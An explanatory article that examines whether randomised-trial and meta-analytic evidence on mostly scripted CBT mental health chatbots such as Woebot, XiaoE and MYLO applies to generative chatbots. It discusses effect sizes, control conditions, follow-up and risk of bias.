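# Does efficacy evidence from scripted mental health chatbots transfer to generative models?

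## Scripted and generative chatbots, and how trials measure benefit

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses with a person, usually by text, to relieve distress or teach ways of coping with it. The best-known ancestor is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built about sixty years ago. ELIZA picked keywords out of what people typed and turned them into questions. If someone mentioned trouble with their mother, it asked them to say more about her. Users found this comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. In the past decade, companies and universities have tested more elaborate programs in randomised trials. Most of these programs deliver some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and test distorted thoughts and change the habits that go with them.

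Most of the programs in those trials are scripted chatbots, which, like ELIZA, give replies that people wrote in advance. Generative chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compose each reply at the moment of use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use generative chatbots for mental health. This range is loose because it mixes surveys of the German and British public with surveys of American chatbot users. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026) found 39 randomised trials up to October 2025, of which 31 tested scripted programs. Whether that evidence applies to generative chatbots depends on how much they have in common with scripted ones.

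### One message through two kinds of program

Woebot, launched in 2017, appears in four of those 39 trials, more than any other chatbot. Its maker, Woebot Health, withdrew the app in 2025. The company had explained how the app worked using the example of a user who types "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me" (Woebot Health, 2024).

Woebot has just asked what the problem is, so the program processes the user's sentence as a description of one. It uses classifiers, which are statistical models trained on labelled examples. One matches the sentence to categories such as relationships, sleep, money worries and symptoms of anxiety. Others check whether the user has strayed from the question and whether the wording suggests danger. This step, called intent detection, gives the sentence two labels: stress or anxiety, and a relationship problem.

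The labels select a branch of a decision tree, a map of every turn the conversation can take. The branch ends with a sentence that names the two problems and asks the user whether that sounds right. A writer composed this sentence and a clinician reviewed it. Woebot Health states that Woebot "does not generate completely new sentences", but it can insert the user's own words into a template. When a reporter for Scientific American told Woebot she was worried about a work deadline, it asked her to look for catastrophizing in the thought and repeated the thought in the question.

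*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first trial of Woebot. The program used the same decision tree for every participant throughout the trial, and fairly described itself as something close to a "choose your own adventure self-help book". When such a program fails, it tends to take the wrong branch or miss a cue. CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* gives an example. Woebot offered helplines to a doctor posing as a depressed user when he wrote that he could do nothing about it now and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it, but the bridge phrase alone did not trigger a response.

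A generative chatbot has no scripted branch for the worry about coworkers. Its developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. For a therapy bot, the prompt might specify a CBT approach and a warm tone, and forbid diagnoses. The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message as one long text, then calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply goes to the user without a clinician reading it first. Because the selection is random, two people who type the same sentence can get different replies, such as a question about what happened at work, reassurance, or advice to speak to a manager.

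Developers therefore surround the model with guardrails, which are checks that block, redirect or rewrite unsafe text. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) describes one such system. One classifier screened every message for intent to harm and kept flagged messages from reaching the model. A second classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise. The prompt forbade diagnosis and medical advice, and a content filter and a list of banned words were used to check each reply before it was sent. The coworker message would pass all the input checks. The output checks are good at catching forbidden words, but it is much less clear that they would catch a polite, relevant reply that is bad advice for this person.

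That arrangement belonged to an experimental version of Woebot that was a hybrid chatbot, meaning a scripted program in which a generative model writes or interprets some of the text. Wysa, another well-known app, started out scripted and now also uses generative AI inside a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. Hybrids vary widely in how much the model does. It may only rephrase the user's problem before the script takes over, or it may write nearly all of the chatbot's replies.

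### What "AI-based" means in a title

Reviewers usually call a scripted chatbot "rule-based" if fixed rules or menus choose the reply, and "retrieval-based" if a trained model picks the best match from a stock of replies. Much of the literature calls retrieval-based chatbots "AI", and sometimes rule-based ones too. This is defensible, since a classifier is machine learning, but "AI" then refers to how the program interprets the user's messages, while most people in 2026 will assume it means that the program generates its replies.

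Reviews of "AI" mental health chatbots include few trials of generative models. Of the 35 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 30 used retrieval-based programs. So did 13 of the 15 trials in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), though Hang, Wu and colleagues explain that their term for these chatbots refers mainly to retrieval-based programs. Of the ten main trials listed in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), one tested a plainly generative chatbot and two tested hybrids. Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues reviewed 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that many products marketed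 as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts.

Reviewers also disagree about individual programs, as the table shows for two Chinese CBT chatbots (XiaoE and XiaoNan) and a Japanese one based on a treatment called the Unified Protocol.

| Chatbot | Li and colleagues | Sohn and colleagues | Hang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | retrieval-based | retrieval-based | retrieval-based | rule-based |
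| XiaoE | generative | retrieval-based | both | type not stated |
| XiaoNan | retrieval-based | generative | retrieval-based | type not stated |
| Unified Protocol chatbot | not included | retrieval-based | not included | hybrid |

Woebot's classification varies between reviews. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found one that classed it as AI-driven and another that classed it as retrieval-based. This matters because Sohn and colleagues had only eight trials in their generative group, so reclassifying one or two of them could noticeably change that group's average.

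### What a trial compares

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison group, called the control, and then compares the two groups' scores. Distressed people often get better anyway, particularly if they signed up at a low point. Random assignment should make this improvement about the same in both groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment.

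Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through social media pages at an American university. A computer assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to a free government ebook about depression in students. Two to three weeks later, everyone received the same questionnaires again. The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, with mild depression starting at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a maximum of 21, and a score of 10 indicates moderate anxiety. Both rely on self-report, and the participants knew whether they had been chatting with a bot or reading an ebook.

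Depression fell more in the Woebot group than in the ebook group. Among participants who completed the study, anxiety fell in both groups. Without the ebook group for comparison, the fall in anxiety would also have looked like an effect of Woebot. Dropout was 31% in the ebook group and 9% in the Woebot group. The main analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, keeping everyone in their original group and filling in missing scores with statistical estimates.

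Effect sizes depend heavily on the choice of control, because a chatbot can beat a waitlist more easily than a workbook. People in a passive control get no intervention during the trial and either sit on a waitlist or only fill in questionnaires. People in an active control get another intervention, such as a workbook, group therapy or a different chatbot. Two British trials of a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO, for example, compared it with ELIZA. An ebook is a weak active control, and many reviews count it separately as an "information" control. Across the reviews that Tieu and colleagues examined, passive controls appeared 57 times, information controls 50 times and stronger active controls 42 times, with some trials counted more than once.

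Trials of this kind measure efficacy, which is whether a treatment works under study conditions, rather than effectiveness, which is whether it works in ordinary use. Fitzpatrick and colleagues paid their participants $10 for each assessment, and the Woebot group talked to the bot about 12 times in two weeks. Someone who downloads an app on their own has no study team expecting to hear from them and may never open it again. Many authors, including Sohn and colleagues, write "effectiveness" when they mean the results of randomised trials, so a paper with that word in its title may not be about ordinary use.

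### Hedges' g, and what 0.31 means in points

Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert each result to a common scale. The usual choice is Hedges' *g*, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the mean), with a correction for small samples:

*g* = *J* × (*M*control − *M*chatbot) / *SD*pooled

*SD*pooled = √{ [(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2) }

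*J* = 1 − 3 / [4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9]

Here *M* is a group's mean score at the end of the trial, *n* is the group's size, and *s* is the standard deviation of its scores. Lower scores mean fewer symptoms, so a positive *g* favours the chatbot. Some reviewers, including Shao and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order and report benefits as negative numbers. The correction *J* is 0.99 in a trial of 70 people, which barely changes the estimate, but in one Woebot trial with 17 adolescents it shrinks the estimate by about 5%.

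Sohn and colleagues found an average *g* of 0.31 for depression. Multiplying *g* by a standard deviation converts it to PHQ-9 points. With a standard deviation of 5, the result is 0.31 × 5 = 1.55, or about 1.6 points on a 27-point scale. Baseline scores in the first Woebot trial were more spread out (standard deviations of 6.65 and 5.17, which pool to about 5.9), so the same *g* would equal about 1.8 points there.

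*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the conventional labels for effect sizes, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.31 means the average chatbot user does better than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The middle severity bands of the PHQ-9 are each about 5 points wide, so 1.6 points is about a third of a band. The bands classify severity and don't measure how much change a person can feel, but an average shift of this size would probably leave most people in the band where they started.

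### Pooling many trials

A meta-analysis combines the *g* values of many trials into a weighted average. Sohn and colleagues used random-effects pooling, which assumes that each trial has its own true effect and estimates the average of these effects. The simplest method assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance, which is hard to believe when the literature includes postpartum women in the United States, health workers in Malawi and people with Parkinson's disease in Japan. In random-effects pooling, each trial's weight is 1/(*v* + τ²), where *v* is the trial's own sampling variance and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects. Large trials still count for more, but their advantage shrinks as τ² grows.

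This variation in true effects is called heterogeneity. A common measure of it, *I*², is the share of the observed spread between results that chance does not explain. In the depression analysis by Sohn and colleagues, *I*² was 85%, which is high. Because *I*² is only a share, researchers use τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, to measure how far apart those effects are.

A pooled result can have two kinds of interval, which readers often confuse. The 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the data estimate the average effect. For depression it ran from 0.17 to 0.46, or about 0.9 to 2.3 PHQ-9 points assuming a standard deviation of 5. When trials are few or their results disagree, the interval can be too wide to be useful. For chatbots built on large language models, Du and colleagues' pooled average was 0.41 with an interval from −0.73 to 1.55, which is compatible with both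 serious harm and enormous benefit.

The 95% prediction interval estimates where the true effect is likely to fall in the next similar study, which is what a clinic would want to know before adopting a new chatbot. It is wider than the confidence interval because it includes both the uncertainty about the average and the spread of true effects around it. It is roughly *g* ± 2 × √(τ² + *SE*²), where *SE* is the standard error of the average. Take an average of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.07, and suppose for illustration that τ is 0.3. The confidence interval is then 0.17 to 0.45, well above zero, while the prediction interval is about −0.3 to 0.9. On those numbers, chatbots help on average, but the next one might do nothing or make people slightly worse. Even the prediction interval only applies to a study that resembles those in the pool, and because four-fifths of the pool is scripted,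 it is far from clear that a trial of a generative model would qualify.

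## What meta-analyses of mostly scripted chatbots found

Many researchers have followed the design of the first Woebot trial. They recruit students or other young adults, give some of them a CBT chatbot for a few weeks and the others something to read, and compare questionnaire scores at the end. In the Woebot trial, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, the chatbot group finished with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 11.1 and the ebook group with 13.7, after adjustment for starting scores. The effect size was 0.44. Anxiety scores hardly differed, and the Woebot group's average was slightly worse.

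Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not contact the students again, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted. The ebook explained depression but taught no CBT, so the trial could not separate the benefit of chatting from that of the CBT exercises. Within the Woebot group, the largest improvement by far was on the question about restlessness or slowed movement, while scores for feeling down, sleep and energy barely changed. This isn't the pattern one would expect from a treatment that lifts mood, though with 34 people and nine questions it may well be noise.

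Later trials tested different programs in different countries, but their designs varied less. Researchers in China tested XiaoE on 148 students for one week, and others tested XiaoNan on 83 students for 16 weeks. A Polish team gave 81 young adults a chatbot called Fido for two weeks. All three teams compared the chatbot with a book or ebook. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of CBT programs, ten of them randomised. Most lasted one to eight weeks. Depression usually fell, but the results for anxiety were mixed.

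### The pooled estimates

*Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) found 13 studies, only four of which were full-scale randomised trials, so there was little evidence to pool at the time.

Four years later, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 trials with 6,089 participants. Only half tested chatbots in the ordinary sense. The rest tested animated characters, guides in virtual reality, and avatar therapy, in which patients who hear voices talk to a digital figure that represents the voice. The average effect was 0.29 for both depression and anxiety, across all the trials and for the ordinary chatbots alone. The search for trials ended in May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about today's generative models.

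Li and colleagues reported an effect on depression more than twice as large, at 0.64. They pooled 15 trials with about 2,200 participants, and 11 of the 15 used scripted chatbots. They also found an effect of 0.70 on general distress, but no clear effect on well-being.

The estimates came back down in 2024. Zhong and colleagues pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants and, according to Tieu and colleagues, found average effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. Linardon and colleagues analysed 176 trials of mental health apps, about 5% of which used chatbot technology. Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, which a medical student wrote with some help from ChatGPT, summarises their results. It reports that apps with a chatbot had an average effect of 0.53 on depression and 0.18 on anxiety, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for all apps.

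Sohn and colleagues then assembled the largest pool of chatbot trials, with 38 for depression and 34 for anxiety. The newest estimate comes from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which included only trials of CBT chatbots in adults with symptoms. It used Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples.

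| Meta-analysis | Trials | Participants | Scripted chatbots | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 | 6,089 | — | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| Li and colleagues | 15 | about 2,200 | 11 of 15 | 0.64 (0.17 to 1.12) | not significant |
| Zhong and colleagues | 18 | 3,477 | — | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Linardon and colleagues, chatbot apps only | about 5% of 176 | — | — | 0.53 (0.33 to 0.74) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.31) |
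| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 7,401 for depression, 7,621 for anxiety | 31 of 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 1,301 | 8 of 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

All six found some benefit for depression. The evidence for anxiety is much weaker. The eight anxiety trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled had closely matching results, with an average effect of almost exactly zero. A meta-analysis of trials in young people, which Tieu and colleagues include in their review, found a similar difference, with average effects of 0.61 for depression and 0.06 for anxiety. Sohn and colleagues' data give an average effect of 0.28 for anxiety, but the results varied widely between trials (*I*² was 94%), so the average depends heavily on which trials are included.

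Yuan and colleagues suggest that the split arose because the chatbots mostly taught people to question their thoughts and plan activities, which suits depression better than anxiety. Therapists often treat anxiety with exposure, in which the patient faces a feared situation in manageable steps, but only one of the ten trials used a chatbot that included it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these reviews tested it by comparing the same chatbot with and without exposure.

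### Why the estimates differ

The reviews drew on many of the same trials, so their six estimates are not independent, and any agreement among them partly reflects shared data. All ten of Yuan and colleagues' trials are also in Sohn and colleagues' pool, as are nine of the 15 that Li and colleagues used. The first Woebot trial is in all three. Yuan and colleagues describe their meta-analysis as the first of CBT chatbots, but Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had published one in May, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, and Hang and colleagues followed in June.

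Different rules for including trials explain much of the disagreement between the meta-analyses. Sohn and colleagues accepted any randomised trial of a chatbot that measured depression or anxiety, whatever the chatbot was for. They therefore included a program that helped people with Parkinson's disease practise smiling and speaking, and another that supported people with type 2 diabetes. These programs seem unlikely to do much for depression. When He and colleagues tested this directly, programs aimed at depression had an average effect of 0.61 on it, compared with 0.18 for programs aimed at something else. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in a similar comparison, so the point is not settled, but including many programs aimed at other problems could easily lower the average.

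Li and colleagues excluded simple rule-based programs but included robots, one of which kept older people company in care homes. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, also excluded static decision trees and accepted only trials that used the PHQ-9. This left 11 trials with 2,220 participants. The average effect was 0.46, higher than Sohn and colleagues' 0.31, but the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.02. Unlike Sohn and colleagues' result, this one was not statistically significant, but Huang and colleagues had fewer trials, the results of those trials varied widely, and their data are compatible with the other reviews' estimates.

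Unusual results also affect the average a lot when a meta-analysis includes few trials. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the chatbot XiaoNan had an effect on depression of 0.95 among 63 Chinese students, while Vitalk had an effect of 0.07 among 487 people in Malawi. Under random-effects pooling, the small XiaoNan trial raises the average more than its size alone would justify.

The subgroup results in the same paper show roughly how much this matters. Yuan and colleagues report an effect of 0.23 for chatbots in messaging services and 0.35 for chatbots in stand-alone apps, but an overall average of 0.40. The average can be higher than both subgroup effects only if the two analyses weighted the trials differently. The subgroup analysis probably ignored the variation in true effects and weighted each trial only by its precision. Combining the subgroups in that way gives an overall effect of about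 0.25. With a standard deviation of 5 on the PHQ-9, the same ten trials show a benefit of either 2 points or about 1.3, depending on how one weights them.

Both weightings are valid because they answer different questions, but the choice between them changes the result by about as much as several of the published reviews differ from each other. Yuan and colleagues' 95% prediction interval, from −0.30 to 1.09, is a fairer summary than either average because it reflects that the next CBT chatbot might do a lot of good or none.

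### Who benefits

Sohn and colleagues grouped their trials by type of participant. The average effect on depression was 0.64 (95% interval 0.20 to 1.09) in clinical samples, 0.34 (0.13 to 0.55) in subclinical samples, meaning people with some symptoms or elevated risk, and 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) in nonclinical samples. With a standard deviation of 5, these effects are about 3.2, 1.7 and 0.4 points on the PHQ-9. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Sohn and colleagues conclude that chatbots help most when depression is more severe.

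They add a caveat about regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high scores to score closer to average the next time. Clinical samples start with higher scores, so they tend to improve more even without treatment. Random assignment should mostly cancel this out. But Sohn and colleagues compared only the final scores, so regression can still distort the result if one group happens to start with higher scores or loses more of its worst-off people.

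Their other point about low scores seems stronger. Someone who starts with 3 points on the PHQ-9 can't improve by 5, so a trial in healthy students has little chance of showing a benefit, however good the chatbot is. Sohn and colleagues also note that the comparison is across trials, which differ in much more than their participants' health.

A bigger problem is what "clinical" means here. Eight of the ten clinical trials recruited people for something other than depression:

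- insomnia
- type 2 diabetes
- arthritis or diabetes
- irritable bowel syndrome
- Parkinson's disease
- panic disorder
- chronic pain
- a place on a waiting list for eating disorder treatment

One of the other two tested Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, on 210 people with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or risk of an eating disorder. The other tested Woebot, a scripted chatbot, on 17 adolescents with diagnosed depression and anxiety. The Woebot study is therefore the only clinical evidence on scripted programs for diagnosed depression in the largest meta-analysis of chatbots.

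The first Woebot trial is in the subclinical group, although 46% of its participants started in the moderately severe or severe range of the PHQ-9. The label reflects how researchers recruited participants and is a poor guide to how depressed they were. Reviewers also apply it inconsistently. The reviews by Yuan and colleagues and by Sohn and colleagues share ten trials but put five of them in different categories. For example, a trial of Woebot in women who had recently given birth is clinical in one review and nonclinical in the other. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the categories.

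He and colleagues found a pattern closer to the opposite of Sohn and colleagues'. The effect on depression was 0.20 in clinical samples and 0.42 in both people with symptoms and the general population, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on anxiety was 0.04 in clinical samples, 0.21 in people with symptoms and 0.40 in the general population, a significant difference. The clinical samples were psychiatric patients, and the pooled studies included avatar therapy, which mainly treats people who hear voices, so this isn't a clean test of chatbots for depression. Still, the three reviews' results all differ, so it is hard to defend the claim that sicker people benefit more.

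Yuan and colleagues found a significantly larger effect on depression in younger adults (0.58) than in middle-aged ones (0.17). But the four trials in younger adults appear to be the Woebot, XiaoE, XiaoNan and Fido trials, which all compared the chatbot with a book, while the trials in older groups mostly used a waitlist or usual care. The ten trials are therefore not enough to tell whether age or the comparison caused the difference. Du and colleagues found no significant effect of age.

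### How long the benefit lasts

Most of the evidence stops when the chatbot does. More than half of the trials in He and colleagues' review had no follow-up at all. Where researchers did check again later, the average effect on depression was 0.16, about half the effect at the end of treatment. It depended on how long they waited:

| Time of follow-up | Effect on depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|
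| up to 8 weeks | 0.30 (−0.01 to 0.61) |
| 9 to 16 weeks | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| 17 weeks or more | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |

If the standard deviation is 5, the last interval rules out a lasting average benefit of more than about 0.8 points. However, the three rows come from different sets of trials, so they don't show a benefit fading in the same people. The trials also include avatars and virtual reality. For anxiety, He and colleagues found an average effect of 0.08 at follow-up, which they could not distinguish from zero.

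Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found effects on depression and anxiety at the end of treatment that were no longer significant three months later, according to Campbell. Only four of the ten trials Yuan and colleagues reviewed followed people up, for one or three months, and the reviewers considered this too little to pool. One of the four was the Polish trial of Fido, and Im and Woo report that the improvement in that trial was still present a month later.

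The reviews also conflict on whether using a chatbot for longer helps. In Sohn and colleagues' data, trials of four weeks or more had estimates two to three times as large as those of shorter trials, but the difference was not statistically significant. For depression, He and colleagues found the reverse, with estimates of 0.57 for programs of up to four weeks and 0.25 for those of nine weeks or more, but this difference was not significant either. Du and colleagues suggest that four to eight weeks may be the best length for rule-based chatbots, although their subgroup analysis showed no significant effect of duration.

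Taken at face value, these findings mean that a scripted chatbot lowers depression scores by one or two points on average, for weeks to perhaps a few months. Its effect on anxiety is smaller or absent. The evidence is strongest for young adults with some symptoms who agreed to join a study, and there is very little on patients with diagnosed depression.

Campbell's comparison of the chatbot results with an effect of about 0.31 for antidepressants is misleadingly favorable to the chatbots. Drug trials measure the benefit over a placebo pill, and people who take a placebo often improve considerably. It is much easier to outperform a waitlist or an ebook. The figure of 0.28 for mental health apps in general is a better comparison, since those trials resemble the chatbot trials and most of the apps had no chatbot. Linardon and colleagues did find a larger effect on depression in apps with a chatbot,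 but that finding rests on about 5% of the apps and compares different trials with each other. If the average chatbot does about as well as the average app, much of the benefit may come from the exercises and mood tracking, and conversation may add fairly little.

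## Control conditions, risk of bias and publication bias

The chatbots may account for only part of the average effect of 0.31 on depression. Some of it could come from participants expecting a new treatment to help, and some from the average leaving out unpublished trials with disappointing results.

### What each control removes

A waitlist accounts for the improvement that would have happened without treatment, because the people on it live through the same weeks and fill in the same questionnaires. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* estimates that this makes up about 35% of the improvement in people treated for depression, based on trials with treatment, placebo and untreated groups.

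A waitlist does not control for the benefits of being treated that come from something other than the therapy program. Participants who get a chatbot know that someone is trying to help them, and they may expect to feel better. Giving the control group an ebook provides some of this attention and hope. Giving them a chatbot without a therapy program also provides novelty and a chance to put a problem into words.

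| What the control group gets | What could still explain a benefit of the therapy chatbot |
|---|---|
| Waitlist or questionnaires only | attention, expectation, information, conversation, therapy exercises |
| Ebook about depression | conversation, therapy exercises, higher expectations of a chatbot |
| Chatbot without a therapy program | therapy exercises |
| CBT workbook | conversation, higher expectations of a chatbot |

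In the last two rows, comparison with a non-therapeutic chatbot tests whether the therapy matters, and comparison with a workbook tests whether delivering the therapy as a conversation helps. Reading the table this way assumes that each ingredient has the same effect with or without the others, which may be wrong if, for example, people only do CBT exercises when a chatbot prompts them.

Specific therapeutic techniques could account for only a small share of the improvement in depression. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants in Digital-Based Psychological Intervention Studies* cites an estimate for face-to-face treatment in which spontaneous recovery explains nearly a third of the improvement. Nonspecific factors, such as having someone listen, explain nearly half, which leaves roughly a fifth for specific techniques.

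The cleanest control is a sham, which looks like the treatment but lacks its active part. Shams are rare in this field. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* describes two trials of an app that trains attention by showing a dot in a chosen position on the screen. The control groups used the same app with the dot in random positions. A sham therapy chatbot is harder to build because it must hold a believable conversation without the active part of the therapy.

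### How waitlists enlarge effects

Psychotherapy researchers have studied this question in the most detail. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression in waitlist controlled trials* (2024), Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues analysed 333 trials. The average effect of therapy was 0.95 standard deviations in trials with a waitlist and 0.63 in trials with usual care (the care participants would have received anyway). The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. The difference came from the control groups, which improved by 0.37 standard deviations on waitlists and 0.64 in usual care.

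This is partly to be expected, since usual care can include real treatment. But being on a waitlist may also be worse than getting no intervention. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* pooled 90 studies of school programs to prevent anxiety and depression. In programs for selected groups of pupils, those who got no intervention ended up 0.37 standard deviations less anxious than those on a waitlist. One possible reason is that people who are waiting for treatment put off making changes themselves. If so, being on a waitlist slows their improvement, which makes the treatment look more effective by comparison.

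Cuijpers and colleagues left out treatments with no human support, so their figures do not cover fully automated chatbots. Mental health apps are a closer match. The Mental Elf, a site that summarises mental health research, reports that the 176 app trials reviewed by Linardon and colleagues showed larger effects when the control group was inactive. Inactive controls are common. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) found that treatment groups in 169 app trials received an average of 6.8 therapy techniques, such as relaxation or problem-solving, while control groups received 0.7.

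The evidence for chatbots is less clear. Du and colleagues found that scripted chatbots had an effect on depression of 0.288 compared with no treatment, which was barely significant, and 0.237 compared with self-help books, which was not significant. With a standard deviation of 5, those effects are about 1.4 and 1.2 points on the PHQ-9. They conclude that scripted chatbots are not superior to established interventions, but their data are too limited to support that. The two estimates are almost the same, and the interval for the comparison with books runs from −0.98 to 1.45, so books could be far better than chatbots or far worse.

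Sohn and colleagues sorted their trials into waitlist or assessment-only controls, information or attention controls, and other active controls, and found no significant difference among the three. Their results varied so much that a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, pooled 21 trials, mostly of scripted chatbots in adolescents and young adults, and found an average effect on mental distress of 0.35. Trials with active controls showed no significant benefit, and their average effect was significantly smaller than in trials with information or passive controls (p = 0.02). The largest effects came from trials with information controls, so giving people something to read seems to be a weak comparison for a chatbot.

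Together, the three reviews suggest that scripted chatbots work better than no treatment and probably better than an ebook, but none shows an advantage over a serious alternative treatment. Feng and colleagues also excluded trials in which the control group used another chatbot, although those trials come closest to isolating the effect of the therapy.

### Chatbots against other chatbots

In the XiaoE trial, reported in *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave 49 students XiaoE, 49 an ebook, and 50 Xiaoai, a Chinese chatbot built for small talk. Most reviews mention the Xiaoai group only in passing. Students in that group had to chat at least once a day on set topics, such as self-esteem and its link to depression on the second day.

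| Group | Change in PHQ-9 after one week | Change after one month | Dropped out by one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoE | −2.44 | −2.20 | 5 of 49 |
| Ebook | −1.40 | −1.01 | 17 of 49 |
| Xiaoai | +0.08 | −0.63 | 20 of 50 |

XiaoE did better than Xiaoai by about 2.5 points after a week, so chatting alone does not explain its effect. Students who chatted with Xiaoai did worse than those given the ebook, although about half of the ebook group had opened it only once. But Xiaoai may have been poorly suited to the task. The trial ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a small-talk program that handles questions about self-esteem badly could be frustrating rather than neutral. If so, the comparison overstates XiaoE's benefit. The comparison also provides little evidence about how a modern general-purpose assistant would do.

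*Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) compared MYLO, a scripted program that asks questions to help people see a problem differently, with a better control, the conversational program ELIZA. The analysis covered 171 students and staff at two British universities who had a single session with one of the two. Participants' average distress about a problem of their choice, rated from 0 to 10, fell from 6.4 to 5.1 with MYLO and from 6.3 to 5.5 with ELIZA, and the difference between the programs was not significant. Depression and anxiety scores also fell in both groups, with no advantage for MYLO. But users rated MYLO as more helpful and spent an average of 13 minutes with it, compared with 5 for ELIZA.

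ELIZA did about as well as MYLO, a program designed around a theory of psychological change. But the difference in distress right after the session works out to an effect size of about 0.14, with a rough interval from −0.16 to 0.44, so MYLO could still have a modest advantage. There was also no untreated group, so people's distress may have faded by itself without either program helping.

A later study, *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, tested the same two programs in older adults. The researchers changed ELIZA's layout to match MYLO's so that participants would judge the conversation and not the interface. This comparison is among the closest to a sham control in the research on scripted chatbots.

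The two chatbot-controlled comparisons gave conflicting results on whether therapeutic content matters. Participants had a week of structured CBT modules with XiaoE and 13 minutes with MYLO. This difference in dose might explain the conflict, but two trials are too few to tell.

### Self-report, dropout and developers

Reviewers usually judge a trial's risk of bias with a Cochrane tool called RoB 2. It covers five possible sources of bias: randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, the measurement of outcomes, and the choice of which results to report. A trial at high risk in any one area is rated high risk overall. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed as high risk, and Feng and colleagues rated 25 of 31 as high risk.

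The most common problem in Sohn and colleagues' trials was how outcomes were measured. Participants rated their own symptoms, and they generally knew whether they had a chatbot. Someone who has spent two weeks with a friendly new app may rate their symptoms as milder than they are, and someone disappointed to get an ebook may rate theirs as worse. Both would make the chatbot look more effective. Interviews by clinicians who don't know which group each participant is in would help, though participants could still let their opinion of the treatment affect what they say.

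Du and colleagues used the same tool but rated the measurement of outcomes as low risk because the questionnaires were validated. Validation shows that a questionnaire tracks depression in people who answer it candidly, but it does not prevent bias when people's answers depend on which group they are in.

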